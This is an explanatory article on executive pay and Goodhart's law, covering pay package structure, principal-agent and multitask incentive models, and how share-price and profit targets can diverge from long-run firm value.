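# Executive pay and Goodhart's law: how share price and growth targets come apart from long-run firm value

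## How executives are paid and what the pay is meant to achieve

Executive compensation is what a company pays its chief executive officer (CEO) and other senior managers for running it. At large listed companies, most of it comes as shares, not cash, and its worth depends on the share price, annual profit, revenue, and the company's rank against its competitors. Boards use these numbers because they cannot pay directly for what shareholders want, which is a company worth more over the long run. Under Goodhart's law, a maxim from monetary economics, a number tends to become a worse guide to the thing it stood for once people have a reason to push it up.

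### Why owners pay for a substitute

The owners of a large company do not run it. They are thousands of pension funds, index funds and individuals, and hardly any of them has a large enough stake to make studying each decision worthwhile. So they elect a board of directors, which hires a CEO. Economists call the shareholders the principal, whose goal the arrangement should serve, and the executive the agent, who acts on the principal's behalf.

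The principal-agent problem arises when an executive's interests differ from the owners' and she knows things they don't. She may prefer running a bigger company to running a more profitable one, or a quiet year to a risky project. She also knows better than the owners how hard she worked and which opportunities she turned down. Either condition alone would cause little trouble. If she wanted exactly what the owners wanted, they wouldn't need to watch her, and if they could see everything, they could give her orders and fire her if she ignored them.

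The obvious fix is to give the executive a slice of the thing the owners care about. That thing is long-run firm value, the present value of all the cash the firm will pay its owners, given what its managers know:

*V* = *C*₁/(1+*r*) + *C*₂/(1+*r*)² + *C*₃/(1+*r*)³ + …

Here *C*₁ is the cash expected next year, *C*₂ is the cash expected the year after, and *r* is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and bearing risk.

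Nobody can write a workable contract on *V*. Most of the cash arrives long after the executive has gone. If a company's payouts grow by 4% a year and *r* is 8%, the first three years supply about 11% of *V* and the first five about 17%. Few people would accept a job whose wages arrived over the following decades. A forecast can't replace the cash either, because managers have the best forecasts, and a CEO whose pay rose with her own projections would have good reason to raise them. If the company and the executive disagreed about *V*, a court would know less about it than either of them.

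So the board picks a performance measure, or proxy: something observable that stands in for long-run value. The simplest contract of this kind is

pay = *a* + *b* × *m*

where *a* is a fixed sum, *m* is the measure, and *b* is the incentive strength, meaning how much pay changes when the measure changes by one unit. The share price is the natural candidate for *m*, since it is the investors' own estimate of *V*. But they make that estimate from what they know, and the managers know more.

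### The parts of a pay package

A CEO's package usually mixes several instruments, and each one depends on a different measure.

| Part | What the executive gets | What its worth depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Fixed cash | No measure |
| Annual bonus | Cash after the year ends | Mostly profit and revenue against targets, plus some nonfinancial goals |
| Stock options | The right to buy shares later at a fixed price | How far the share price rises above that fixed price |
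| Restricted shares | Shares, after a waiting period | The share price, and staying in the job |
| Performance shares | A number of shares that varies with results | The share price, multiplied by a score on preset goals |

The fixed price in an option is usually the market price on the day of the award, according to WTOP's *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026). When it expires, an option to buy at $50 is worth $10 if the shares trade at $60, and nothing if they trade at $45 or $20. Its holder gains from a price above $50 but loses nothing more as the price falls further below it, which is a reason to take gambles. A restricted share loses a dollar for every dollar the price falls, but it still has value after a bad decade. The pay consultants Hylas and Sine (2025), in *Pulse on Pay*, call restricted stock the form of share pay "least intuitively linked to performance" for this sort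 of reason, since an executive can collect on it just by staying.

Performance shares (performance share units, or PSUs) address that complaint by making the number of shares depend on results, most commonly over three years. A popular test is relative total shareholder return. Total shareholder return (TSR) is the share price change plus dividends over a period, as a percentage of the starting price. For the relative measure, the board ranks the company's TSR against those of a peer group. Colucci (2025), in *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design*, found relative TSR in 58% of the performance share awards of CEOs in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. He attributes its appeal partly to "perceived objectivity", because the board does not have to set its own financial target. Under this test, the share price affects both how many shares the executive gets and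 what each is worth.

### One grant from award to sale

Suppose a board gives its CEO a long-term award worth $10.5 million when the share price is $50. It splits the award into 60,000 restricted shares ($3 million) and 150,000 performance shares ($7.5 million). These proportions are ordinary. *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives S&P 500 figures for 2025 of $3.5 million in restricted stock and $7.1 million in performance awards.

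The company reports about $10.5 million of share pay for the year, but the CEO has so far received nothing she can spend. Headline pay figures in general are increasingly accounting estimates made at the grant date rather than cash received (Randall, 2026, *S&P 500 CEO pay hits $17.5M as equity awards reshape executive compensation*).

The restricted shares vest in three equal batches of 20,000. Shares or options vest when they become the executive's own and can usually be sold. If the share price is $54, $57 and $60 on the three anniversaries, the batches are worth $1.08 million, $1.14 million and $1.2 million as they vest.

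The performance shares vest at the end of year three. By then the share price has risen from $50 to $60 and the company has paid $3 a share in dividends, so TSR is 13/50, or 26%. The CEO gets half of the 150,000 target shares if the company's TSR ranks at the 25th percentile of its peers, all of them at the 55th, and double at the 75th or above, with a sliding scale in between. The company ranks at the 65th percentile, halfway between the 55th and 75th, so she gets 150% of the target, or 225,000 shares worth $13.5 million. This brings the total from the grant to $16.92 million.

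A small difference in the share price on the last day can change the payout a lot. If the price had been $63 instead of $60, and the resulting TSR of 32% had lifted the company to the 75th percentile, she would have received 300,000 performance shares along with the last 20,000 restricted ones. That day's vesting would have been worth $20.16 million instead of $14.7 million, a 37% increase from a 5% higher price. Many boards average the price over several weeks, which reduces the effect of a one-day spike but does much less to reduce the effect of a good quarter.

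After vesting, the company typically withholds some shares for tax, and its guidelines may oblige her to keep a holding worth several times her salary. She can sell the rest at the next permitted opportunity. Once she has sold, nothing that happens to the company in year four or year ten changes what this grant paid her. But boards usually make a new award every year, so she will have two or three others still waiting to vest, and she would lose much of that if she quit. Her wealth therefore stays exposed to the share price for as long as she holds the job, but at any point only to its movements over the next few years.

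### Why boards turned to shares

In *CEO Incentives*, a 1990 Harvard Business Review article, the economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy argued that changes in American executive pay during the 1970s and 1980s had little to do with company performance. They reported that CEO pay was no more variable than the pay of hourly and salaried employees.

In their academic paper of the same year, *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) estimated how much a CEO's wealth changed with that of the shareholders. Counting salary and bonus, options, shares already owned, and the chance of losing the job, they found a change of $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholder wealth. In the notation above, with shareholder wealth as the measure, *b* was 0.00325. A CEO who spent $10 million of the owners' money on a pointless new headquarters would lose about $32,500, and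 might still want the building.

How weak that incentive is depends on the decision at stake. At a company worth $10 billion, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the same CEO $3.25 million, which most people would work hard to avoid. The figure is therefore clearer evidence of weak discipline over perks and pet projects than over big strategic choices. Jensen and Murphy thought it was too low overall. Most of the incentive came from share ownership, yet most CEOs held trivial fractions of their companies, and those fractions had shrunk over fifty years. Jensen and Murphy suspected that political pressure, from the public and inside companies, kept boards from offering large rewards for success. They recommended stronger incentives and argued that the link between pay and performance mattered more than the level of pay.

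Boards moved toward share-based pay in the 1990s, helped by a rising stock market that made it attractive to executives. Between 1970 and 1996, the median cash pay of S&P 500 CEOs slightly more than doubled after inflation, while their median total pay, including gains on options, nearly quadrupled.

The advice to raise *b* is based on the belief that *m*, shareholder wealth as the market measures it today, is close enough to long-run value to reward heavily. Jensen and Murphy later warned, with Wruck, that executives who manage reported earnings to meet analysts' forecasts "destroy organizational value".

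### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the general danger in a 1975 work on monetary policy. Central banks had noticed that the quantity of money moved in step with other things they cared about, such as spending, and tried to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. Goodhart warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In this case, the regularity broke down because banks and borrowers changed their behaviour when the authorities tried to use it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the warning and sorts its modern uses into four variants.

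Most people know Goodhart's law in a later, snappier wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In their glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, Parker, Parsons and Azevedo trace this wording to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits in British universities.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a metric that helps to improve a system until people pursue it so hard that further effort is wasted or harmful. This account is more useful than the popular version of Goodhart's law, which is too strong if taken literally. If every target became useless on becoming a target, boards should simply pay flat salaries. Manheim and Garrabrant's account instead suggests that boards need to judge how strongly they can tie pay to a measure before it stops helping. An incentive of $3.25 per $1,000 might be safe even if one ten times as strong is not.

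Steven Kerr, a management scholar, made a blunter complaint in his essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was that universities hope for good teaching but reward published research, so professors neglect their students. The professors are responding sensibly to a reward that missed the goal from the start. This differs from Goodhart's law, in which a regularity holds for a while and then breaks. One cause Kerr gave was a fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads organisations to reward what they can count and hope that the rest will follow. The use of relative TSR in 58% of performance share awards, partly for its perceived objectivity, fits this pattern.

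A board can correct Kerr's folly, in which it rewards the wrong measure, by choosing a better one. That may not solve the problem described by Goodhart's law, because the better measure may also become unreliable once executives are paid to meet it.

### What a typical package looks like now

Median pay for an S&P 500 CEO reached $17.5 million in 2026, up 63% from 2017, according to figures Randall takes from the Conference Board, a business research group. Salary is a small part of that, making up 8% of the package at companies with at least $50 billion in revenue. *CFO pay surged 8% last year* (Estrada, 2026) reports that long-term incentives account for 73% of CEO pay across 140 large companies. The median doesn't show extremes such as Tesla's $158.4 billion award to Elon Musk, which one data firm excluded as an outlier, according to *Executive pay climbed again in 2025* (Gioino, 2026).

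The forms of executive pay have changed since the 1990s. Options were once the main way of giving executives a stake in the share price, but the proportion of S&P 500 companies using them fell from 47% in 2019 to 33% in 2026, according to the same Conference Board data. Performance shares are now used by 91% of companies. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Beyond the PSU Mandate* (2026) attributes their spread partly to proxy advisors, the firms that tell institutional investors how to vote. These advisors expected performance shares to make up at least half of an executive's annual long-term award, and a board that fell short risked a bad result in the shareholder vote on pay.

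*What Companies Reward*, by Hodgson and Jones, reviews company filings from 2023 to 2025. Annual bonuses depend mainly on profit and revenue. Just over half of companies add nonfinancial goals such as safety or customer outcomes, and S&P 500 companies that do so typically give them about 30% of the weight. Such goals are rare in long-term awards, which are based mainly on total shareholder return (TSR), profit, return on capital and revenue. The part of pay with the longest horizon therefore depends most on market and accounting numbers. Hodgson and Jones also caution that financial measures are not necessarily rigorous, since boards can leave costs they consider exceptional out of the profit figure they use.

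"Long-term" in executive pay mostly means three years. Benedict and Sayo (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season*, found that three-year vesting has become increasingly standard over the past five fiscal years, as companies dropped both shorter and longer schedules. Fewer than 10% of S&P 500 companies grant time-based shares with an extended horizon. Some investors now want longer periods, and the proxy advisor ISS has begun to view combined vesting and mandatory holding periods of at least five years as a positive. Five years still covers only about a sixth of the value of the steady company in the earlier calculation.

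## When paying on a measure helps and when it does harm

Tying an executive's pay to a measure gives her a reason to raise that measure, and whether the owners gain depends on how she raises it. If pay = *a* + *b* × *m*, where *m* is the measure, the board has to decide how large to make *b*. For a long time, economists' main reason for keeping *b* low was risk.

### The risk model and what it leaves out

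In the classic agency model, which Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out in a simple form, there is one kind of effort, and output equals effort plus luck. An executive whose pay moves one for one with output works exactly as hard as the owners would like. But she also carries all the luck, and if she dislikes risk she will want extra pay for that. The best compromise is

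*b*\* = 1/(1 + *k*σ²*c*)

where *k* is how strongly she dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and *c* is how fast extra effort becomes unpleasant. An executive who doesn't mind risk (*k* = 0) should get *b* = 1.

Strong incentives can be expensive in this model, but they never lead anyone to do the wrong task, because the model includes only one. Gibbons admits to some embarrassment that the model cannot represent the problem in the title of Kerr's essay, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B."

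Paying on a measure can work well when the measure covers most of what the owner wants, as the number of windshields installed does for an installer. Gibbons cites Lazear's study of a company that installs car windshields, where output rose after a switch from salaries to piece rates. The installers worked harder, and the new scheme attracted people who stood to gain from it. Sears paid its car mechanics on the profit from repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics talked customers into unnecessary ones. California officials prepared to close the business across the state, and Sears dropped the plan in 1992. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) takes a similar example from an earlier survey, in which AT&T paid software engineers by the line of code, a poor measure of working software, and got programs longer than they needed to be.

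### Baker's formula

Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, names Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) and a 1992 article by the economist George Baker as the first economic models of Kerr's problem. Baker's argument works even if the executive doesn't mind risk. It depends on her knowing, when the board doesn't, how much good her effort will do in the situation at hand.

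Suppose one unit of effort adds *v* to long-run value and *p* to the measure. Both depend on circumstances, and the executive sees them before she acts. We choose units so that *v* and *p* each average 1. Effort *e* gives her a disutility of *e*²/2.

Her effort earns her *b* × *p* × *e*, so she does best by choosing *e* = *bp*. The value of the effort, *v*, appears nowhere in that choice. She works hard when the measure is easy to move. The surplus, meaning the value she creates minus the cost of her effort, is then on average

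*b* × E[*vp*] − *b*² × E[*p*²]/2

where E stands for the average over all circumstances. The board cares about her effort cost as well as the value, because it has to make the job worth taking. Write σ_V and σ_P for the standard deviations of *v* and *p*, and ρ for the correlation between them. Since both average 1, E[*vp*] = ρσ_Vσ_P + 1 and E[*p*²] = σ_P² + 1. The surplus is largest at

*b*\* = (ρσ_Vσ_P + 1)/(σ_P² + 1)

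An executive might push sales in two equally common situations. In the first, a unit of effort wins lasting customers and adds 1.5 to value. In the second, it mostly pulls forward next year's orders and adds 0.5. If the measure also rises by 1.5 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, ρ is 1, the best *b* is 1, and the owners lose no surplus. If the measure instead rises by 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second, ρ is −1 and the best *b* falls to 0.6. At that *b*, the owners get only 36% of the surplus they could have if they saw what she sees and could direct her effort. At *b* = 1, they get 20%.

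With ρ = 0 and the same spreads, the best *b* is still 0.8. Extra effort raises both value and the measure on average, so it is worth paying for even when the measure doesn't indicate when effort is most valuable. The best *b* falls to zero only if the measure strongly tends to reward effort when it is less valuable.

### Two tasks and the angle between them

Executives also choose between kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this problem is mathematically nearly the same as Baker's, because effort in each of his situations can count as a separate task. Gibbons credits Feltham and Xie (1994) with the simplest version that has explicit tasks.

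Suppose an executive puts effort *r* into research and *s* into selling before the year-end. Long-run value is 4*r* + *s*. The measure, this year's profit, is *r* + 4*s*. Her effort costs her (*r*² + *s*²)/2, and she doesn't mind risk. The owners would like *r* = 4 and *s* = 1, which economists call the first best. It creates value of 17 at a cost of 8.5, for a surplus of 8.5.

She instead maximises *b*(*r* + 4*s*) − (*r*² + *s*²)/2, so she chooses *r* = *b* and *s* = 4*b*. Value is then 8*b*, the cost is 8.5*b*², and the surplus is 8*b* − 8.5*b*².

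| Incentive strength *b* | Research *r* | Selling *s* | Measure | Value | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 4.25 | 2 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.88 | 8 | 3.76 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 12.75 | 6 | 4.78 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 17 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| First best | 4 | 1 | 8 | 17 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Paying on profit helps up to about *b* = 0.47, and each increase beyond that does harm. The measure and value both keep rising up to *b* = 1, but at that point the owners are paying for 8.5 of effort to get 8 of value, so they would have been better off with a flat salary and no effort at all.

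Profit is 8 at the best *b* and also 8 in the first best, where value is more than four times as high. Profit is always the same in these two cases in this model, so a board that knew exactly how much profit an ideal executive would deliver could get that profit and still miss out on most of the value.

The general result is easiest to see as geometry. Draw the effects of the two tasks on value as an arrow, **f** = (4, 1), and their effects on the measure as another, **g** = (1, 4). The executive's effort always points along **g**. A higher *b* makes her work harder in that direction but can't turn her toward **f**. With θ for the angle between the arrows and |**f**| and |**g**| for their lengths, the best incentive is

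*b*\* = (|**f**|/|**g**|) × cos θ

The length ratio only corrects for units. If a little effort moves the measure a lot, each point of the measure should earn less. Substituting *b*\* back into the surplus gives

best attainable surplus = first-best surplus × cos²θ

Baker (2000, 2002) proposed using cos θ to measure distortion, and *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) showed that cos²θ is the share of the surplus that remains. In the example, θ is about 62° and cos²θ is 0.22, so 1.88 of the original surplus of 8.5 remains.

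A small misalignment between a measure and firm value loses little of the surplus. An angle of 10° loses 3% and 30° loses 25%, but 60° loses 75%. So imperfection alone is a weak argument against using a measure.

At 90°, paying on profit adds no value. This would happen if year-end selling damaged the company, so that value was 4*r* − *s*. The gain from research and the harm from selling would then cancel at every *b*, and all the effort would be wasted. If each unit of selling destroyed two units of value, value would fall as profit rose.

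A second measure can reduce the angle to zero. If the board could also measure research directly, paying her 0.25 per unit of profit and 3.75 per unit of research would make her choose *r* = 4 and *s* = 1, the first best. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, shows that this works in general when there are as many independent measures as tasks, and sometimes with fewer. A court must also be able to check the measures, which is often doubtful for things like customer surveys.

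### Why a high correlation proves nothing

A measure can have tracked value in the past and still be a bad basis for pay, though boards and their advisers might naturally judge it by that record. The example shows this once it includes the state of the economy. Value becomes 4*r* + *s* + *z* and profit becomes *r* + 4*s* + *z*, where *z* is a shock that averages zero and typically moves both by about 100.

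The executive can't influence *z*, and *z* doesn't change what she earns from another hour of selling. She still picks *r* = *b* and *s* = 4*b*, and the owners still lose 78% of the first-best surplus at the best *b*. But an analyst who collected figures from many such companies, with *b* anywhere between 0 and 1, would find a correlation above 0.999 between profit and value. The analyst could rely on that correlation for forecasting, but a board that set *b* = 1 because of it would do worse than if it paid a flat salary.

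A company can also make the opposite mistake and reject a useful measure because it correlates poorly with the company's value. Suppose a measure equals 4*r* + *s* plus a huge shock unrelated to that value. The correlation is close to zero, but *b* = 1 still produces the first best for an executive who doesn't mind risk.

Gibbons reports that Baker illustrates this point with a division's accounting earnings and the company's share price. The two may correlate strongly because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones. Paying managers on earnings would therefore lead them to neglect the long run, however strong the correlation.

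The ρ in Baker's formula is a different correlation, between the *effects* of effort on value and on the measure. A board can't estimate it from past profits and share prices. It would need evidence of how value changes when executives change what they do, for example after a change in *b*, and such evidence is scarcer. A regularity of the sort Goodhart described can break down when shocks that nobody controlled produced most of it and the pay plan then adds movements in the measure without matching movements in value.

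Noise still matters if the executive dislikes risk. Budde's decomposition, which builds on Feltham and Xie, handles it with a separate factor:

surplus = first best × cos²θ × 1/(1 + *k*σ²/|**g**|²)

Averaging the share price over several weeks mainly improves the last factor. If risk halves the surplus in the example, from 1.88 to 0.94, removing all the noise only brings it back to 1.88, well below 8.5.

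### Work that nobody measures

Profit-based pay in the example produces some research, though too little. It produces some because the two tasks don't interfere with each other, but most executives' tasks do. If an hour of selling makes an hour of research more tiring, say by adding 0.2*rs* to the effort cost, the attainable share of the first best drops from 22% to 9%. If the tasks make each other easier to the same degree, it rises to 38%. Budde adjusts the angle to allow for this. The share depends on how far the effort the measure produces points away from the effort the owners want.

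Universities provide some evidence of such competition. Thiele describes how the business school at the University of Rochester changed its evaluation and rewards in the early 1990s to encourage better teaching. Teaching improved significantly, and research output fell.

Holmstrom and Milgrom took the case in which an important task has no measure at all. For an agent who doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, their formula comes down to

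*b*\* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *D*

*B*₁ is the value added by one more unit of the measured task, and *B*₂ is the value added by one more unit of the unmeasured task. *D* is how much of the unmeasured task she drops for each extra unit of the measured one. If the measured task is worth $10 a unit and the other $8, and each extra unit displaces half a unit of the other, the right incentive is $6 instead of $10. If the measured task is still worth $10 but the unmeasured task is instead worth $15 and *D* is 0.8, the formula gives −$2. Fining people for good results is pointless when they can always do worse without losing anything, so the best incentive is then zero. This holds even if the board can measure the measured task perfectly.

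Their strongest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder divides his time between speed and detail, and is happy to work up to a point without extra pay. Under a fixed fee, he doesn't care how he divides his time, so he is willing to do it as the client asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads him to spend all his time on speed, and a penalty for speed leads him to spend it all on detail. The fixed fee is therefore better than either, whether or not he dislikes risk.

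The all-or-nothing jump comes from assuming that the builder doesn't care which task he spends his time on. If he takes some professional pride in detail, a small bonus won't eliminate it, and the answer moves back toward a weak incentive. The assumption that executives will follow instructions under a flat salary is also doubtful, because a CEO who likes running a bigger company will still like it when her pay doesn't depend on results.

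Holmstrom and Milgrom point to several patterns that fit their theory. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while the managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive. They argue that strong rewards for current sales don't tempt the franchisee to run the restaurant down because he owns its long-term value. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own salespeople or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. These patterns predate the theory and have other possible explanations, so they are fairly weak support for it.

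*Performance Measure Properties* (2007), a study of incentive systems for car dealership managers, is a more direct check on the theory. Dealerships put the most weight on measures with less distortion, less risk and less room for manipulation, and they used promotions and other after-the-fact rewards to discourage manipulation. These employers seem to behave as the theory recommends. The boards of large companies may not, since they see far less of what their managers do than a dealership owner does.

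Jensen and Murphy estimated that a CEO's wealth changed by about $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholder wealth, and they suspected that political pressure kept this incentive weak. A year later, Holmstrom and Milgrom offered a reason why companies might sensibly choose weak incentives. Both explanations fit the low figure, so it can't show which is right. That depends on how much of a CEO's important work the measure leaves out.

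A company can split a salesperson's job. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A CEO is responsible for everything, so the board mostly can't split that job. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) argue in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that a board can instead hire someone who already favors the badly measured goal.

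Share-based pay is meant to give the CEO an owner's stake in the business, like the franchisee's. A share is a claim on the whole company, including its reputation, research and staff loyalty, which annual profit measures poorly. If investors could see changes in these as well as the CEO can, the share price would reflect her work on them, and the case for weak incentives would largely disappear. To the extent that they can't, she has to choose, like the builder, between visible work and work that investors don't see.

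### What the models assume

The formulas above assume that pay rises in a straight line with the measure. In real packages, like the performance shares in the earlier example, pay rises faster over some ranges of the measure than others, so *b* depends on the measure's current level.

Pay that rises in a straight line with the measure is not always best, even in theory. Gibbons describes a result by Mirrlees that a contract with a single hurdle, and very low pay below it, can beat any straight-line contract in the risk model. Holmstrom and Milgrom replied that people work day by day and can see how they are doing, so an executive who has passed the hurdle by September has no reason to try in October. They showed that a straight-line contract is best in such a setting, under fairly strong assumptions about tastes and luck.

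The shape of a pay contract also matters because executives can gamble. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, consider an agent who can add risk to results without improving them on average. If he doesn't mind risk and can't be made to pay the company, profit is highest when his pay rises in a straight line with results, since a contract that curved upward would reward him for gambling. *Initiative* (2025) reaches a different conclusion for cases where the owners want the agent to try something uncertain. Poor results are then partly good news, because they suggest that the agent tried, and the best contract makes pay rise steeply with good results and fall more gently with poor ones, much like a stock option. The right shape depends on whether the board worries more about reckless gambles or timidity. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask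 principal-agent problems*, study a manager overseeing several projects and find that effort becomes too concentrated and risk-taking too low. They also describe the best schemes as generally "fragile" to small changes.

Changing the shape of the pay contract does not change the angle between profit and firm value, though. In the research-and-selling example, an executive whose pay depends only on profit will reach any given profit in the way that is easiest for them, with four units of selling for each unit of research, whether the contract uses bonuses, hurdles or options. No such contract can achieve more than 22% of the first best.

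The models also let the board set any fixed salary, even a negative one. In the example, an executive with no better offer elsewhere would have to pay the company 1.88 for the job, because the profit-based pay alone more than compensates her for her effort. Thiele calculates that if she can't pay, the board halves the incentive to about 0.24 and the owners keep 0.94. This limit probably matters less for a CEO whose outside offers already require the board to pay a large salary.

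The assumption that matters most for Goodhart's law is that the board knows the two arrows, which it needs to calculate *b*\*, and that they don't change. Suppose a board has correctly set *b* at 0.47, and the executive then discovers a third activity, an accounting device that adds 4 to profit per unit and nothing to value, and takes the same effort as the others. The best *b* is now 0.24. If the board leaves it at 0.47, the surplus falls from 1.88 to 0.11, while reported profit nearly doubles, from 8 to 15.5.

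## Share price as the measure, and what happens when shares vest

A bonus based on profit can reward an executive for an accounting device that adds nothing to the company's value. Paying executives in shares seems to avoid this, because investors who recognise the device won't pay more for the shares. If investors expect today's research to earn money in ten years, they will pay more now. On this view, an efficient share price, meaning one that fully reflects what investors can know, already includes the company's expected long-run earnings.

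Michael Jensen used this argument in 1986 to dismiss complaints that the stock market makes managers short-sighted, so that they give up long-run value to raise a near-term measure. He blamed such behavior on managers who cared too little about the share price because they held few shares, earned bonuses on accounting profit, or misunderstood what moves share prices. If he was right, paying managers in shares would fix the problem.

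Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, accepted Jensen's premise but rejected his conclusion. In Stein's model, investors are rational and don't overpay on average, but managers who care about the current share price still give up good investments, and those who care about it more give up more.

### Inflated earnings that fool nobody

Managers in the model can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, and investors can't see how much they have done this. Stein's examples are choices that company accounts don't show separately. A company can skimp on looking after its customers, which looks like good cost control until they leave. It can also keep its prices high when lower ones would have won customers for years. A new factory is different because anyone can see whether the company built it.

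Investors use a firm's reported earnings to forecast its later earnings, so a manager who wants a high share price has a reason to inflate what the firm reports. Investors know this and subtract the inflation they expect. But they can't tell which managers have inflated earnings, so they subtract just as much from the earnings of a manager who hasn't.

A simplified version shows why she gives in. Suppose she puts weight *w* on today's market value and 1 − *w* on long-run value, as she would if she planned to sell a fraction *w* of her shares now and keep the rest for good. Each $1 million of profit beyond what investors expected raises the company's market value by $*k* million. Inflating profit by $*x* million destroys $*x*²/2 million of long-run value, so the first $1 million costs the company $0.5 million and the fifth costs it $4.5 million.

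A little more inflation gains her *wk* per unit through the share price and costs her (1 − *w*)*x* through long-run value. She stops where the two are equal:

*x* = *wk*/(1 − *w*)

Investors' expectations don't appear in the formula because they lower the price by an amount that is already fixed when she acts, so they don't change her gain from the next unit.

With *k* = 10 and *w* = 0.2, she inflates profit by $2.5 million and destroys about $3.1 million of value. Her payoff is 0.2 times the change in market value plus 0.8 times the change in long-run value. The table shows this payoff in millions of dollars.

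| | Investors expect no inflation | Investors expect $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't inflate | 0 | −5.6 |
| She inflates by $2.5 million | 2.5 | −3.1 |

The manager does 2.5 better by inflating, whether or not investors expect her to. Investors therefore expect it, and the outcome is −3.1, although both sides could have had 0. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The manager would gladly promise to stop, but nobody could check whether she had.

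Investors know how much managers inflate earnings, so they can subtract that amount and still learn how the business is doing. Ignoring earnings would therefore be irrational, even though it would remove the temptation to inflate them.

The popular form of Goodhart's law doesn't fit Stein's model, because the share price stays as accurate as before. But the company is worth less, and a board that checked only the price's accuracy would miss the loss.

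If *w* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss falls from $3.1 million to $0.6 million. The number of shares she owns makes no difference, because a CEO who owns ten times as many and sells the same fraction makes the same choice. Jensen and Murphy's estimate of $3.25 for every $1,000 of shareholder wealth therefore does not measure how short-sighted a CEO's incentives are.

### What Stein's model implies

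In the full model, *k* comes from how investors forecast. Earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is gone the next year, and nobody sees the two separately. Investors treat a fraction α of any surprise as lasting, where

α = √(*q*²/4 + *q*) − *q*/2

and *q* is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the temporary ones. If the two vary equally, α is about 0.62. An extra dollar of profit then makes investors expect another 62 cents every year from then on, and at a yearly return of 8% that adds about $7.70 to the company's value. A *k* of 10 needs an α of 0.8.

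Stein's result can also be written as a hurdle rate *h*, the lowest return at which the manager will make a hidden investment that pays off the following year:

1 + *h* = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *w*) × (1 + *w*α/*r*)

If she sells nothing (*w* = 0), the hurdle is *r*, as the owners would want. If she sells 5% of her shares and α is only 0.1, the hurdle rises from 8% to about 21%. With α at 0.62, it would be 58%, which is implausible for a real company. The model leaves out most of what might restrain her, such as a board that asks questions or a wish to be hired again, so the predicted direction is more credible than the predicted size.

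Stein used the hurdle rate to answer evidence that Jensen had relied on. McConnell and Muscarella had found in 1985 that the share prices of companies outside the oil industry rise when they announce more investment. Jensen inferred that managers have no reason to cut investment to please the market. But if managers reject every project that returns less than 21%, any project they announce must be very good, and investors should welcome it more than one that had only cleared 8%. Stein's model therefore also predicts a price rise on the announcement, so the finding doesn't show which of the two was right.

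Jensen also pointed to young biotechnology companies such as Genentech, which had high share prices while they invested heavily and lost money. Stein replied that current earnings are a poor guide to the future of a company whose product doesn't exist yet. α is low for such companies, so their managers have little temptation to inflate current earnings. The pressure should be greater at mature companies, where this year's profit is a good guide to next year's.

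Stein had only suggestive evidence that real companies behave this way. One example was Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms. At first, Analog's income statement did not include those firms' losses. After a 1985 change in accounting standards added them, the subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while research inside Analog kept growing. This is a single company, and its venture investments might have fallen for other reasons.

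### When current shareholders want the price too high

In Stein's model, shareholders lose from the inflation and would stop it if they could. Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006) described a market in which current shareholders want the CEO to raise the short-term price because they hope to sell at that price.

Their model depends on investors disagreeing and on limits to short selling, the practice of borrowing shares and selling them to profit from a fall in price. Suppose a company can choose between two projects. Everyone agrees that the first is worth $55 a share. The second is new and exciting, and a fair estimate of its worth is $50 a share. Next year, half of all investors will think the second project is worth $70 and the other half $30, though nobody yet knows who will be on which side. If the pessimists can't sell short, they can only stay out of the market, and if the optimists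 have enough money to hold every share, the price will be $70.

Shareholders who intend to sell next year prefer the second project, though it is worth less, because they gain $15 a share compared with the first, and the buyers overpay by $20. The best contract for these shareholders pays the CEO on next year's price and lets her sell her shares soon. A board that wrote such a contract would be serving the firm's current owners, so warning it that short vesting periods encourage short-termism wouldn't change its mind.

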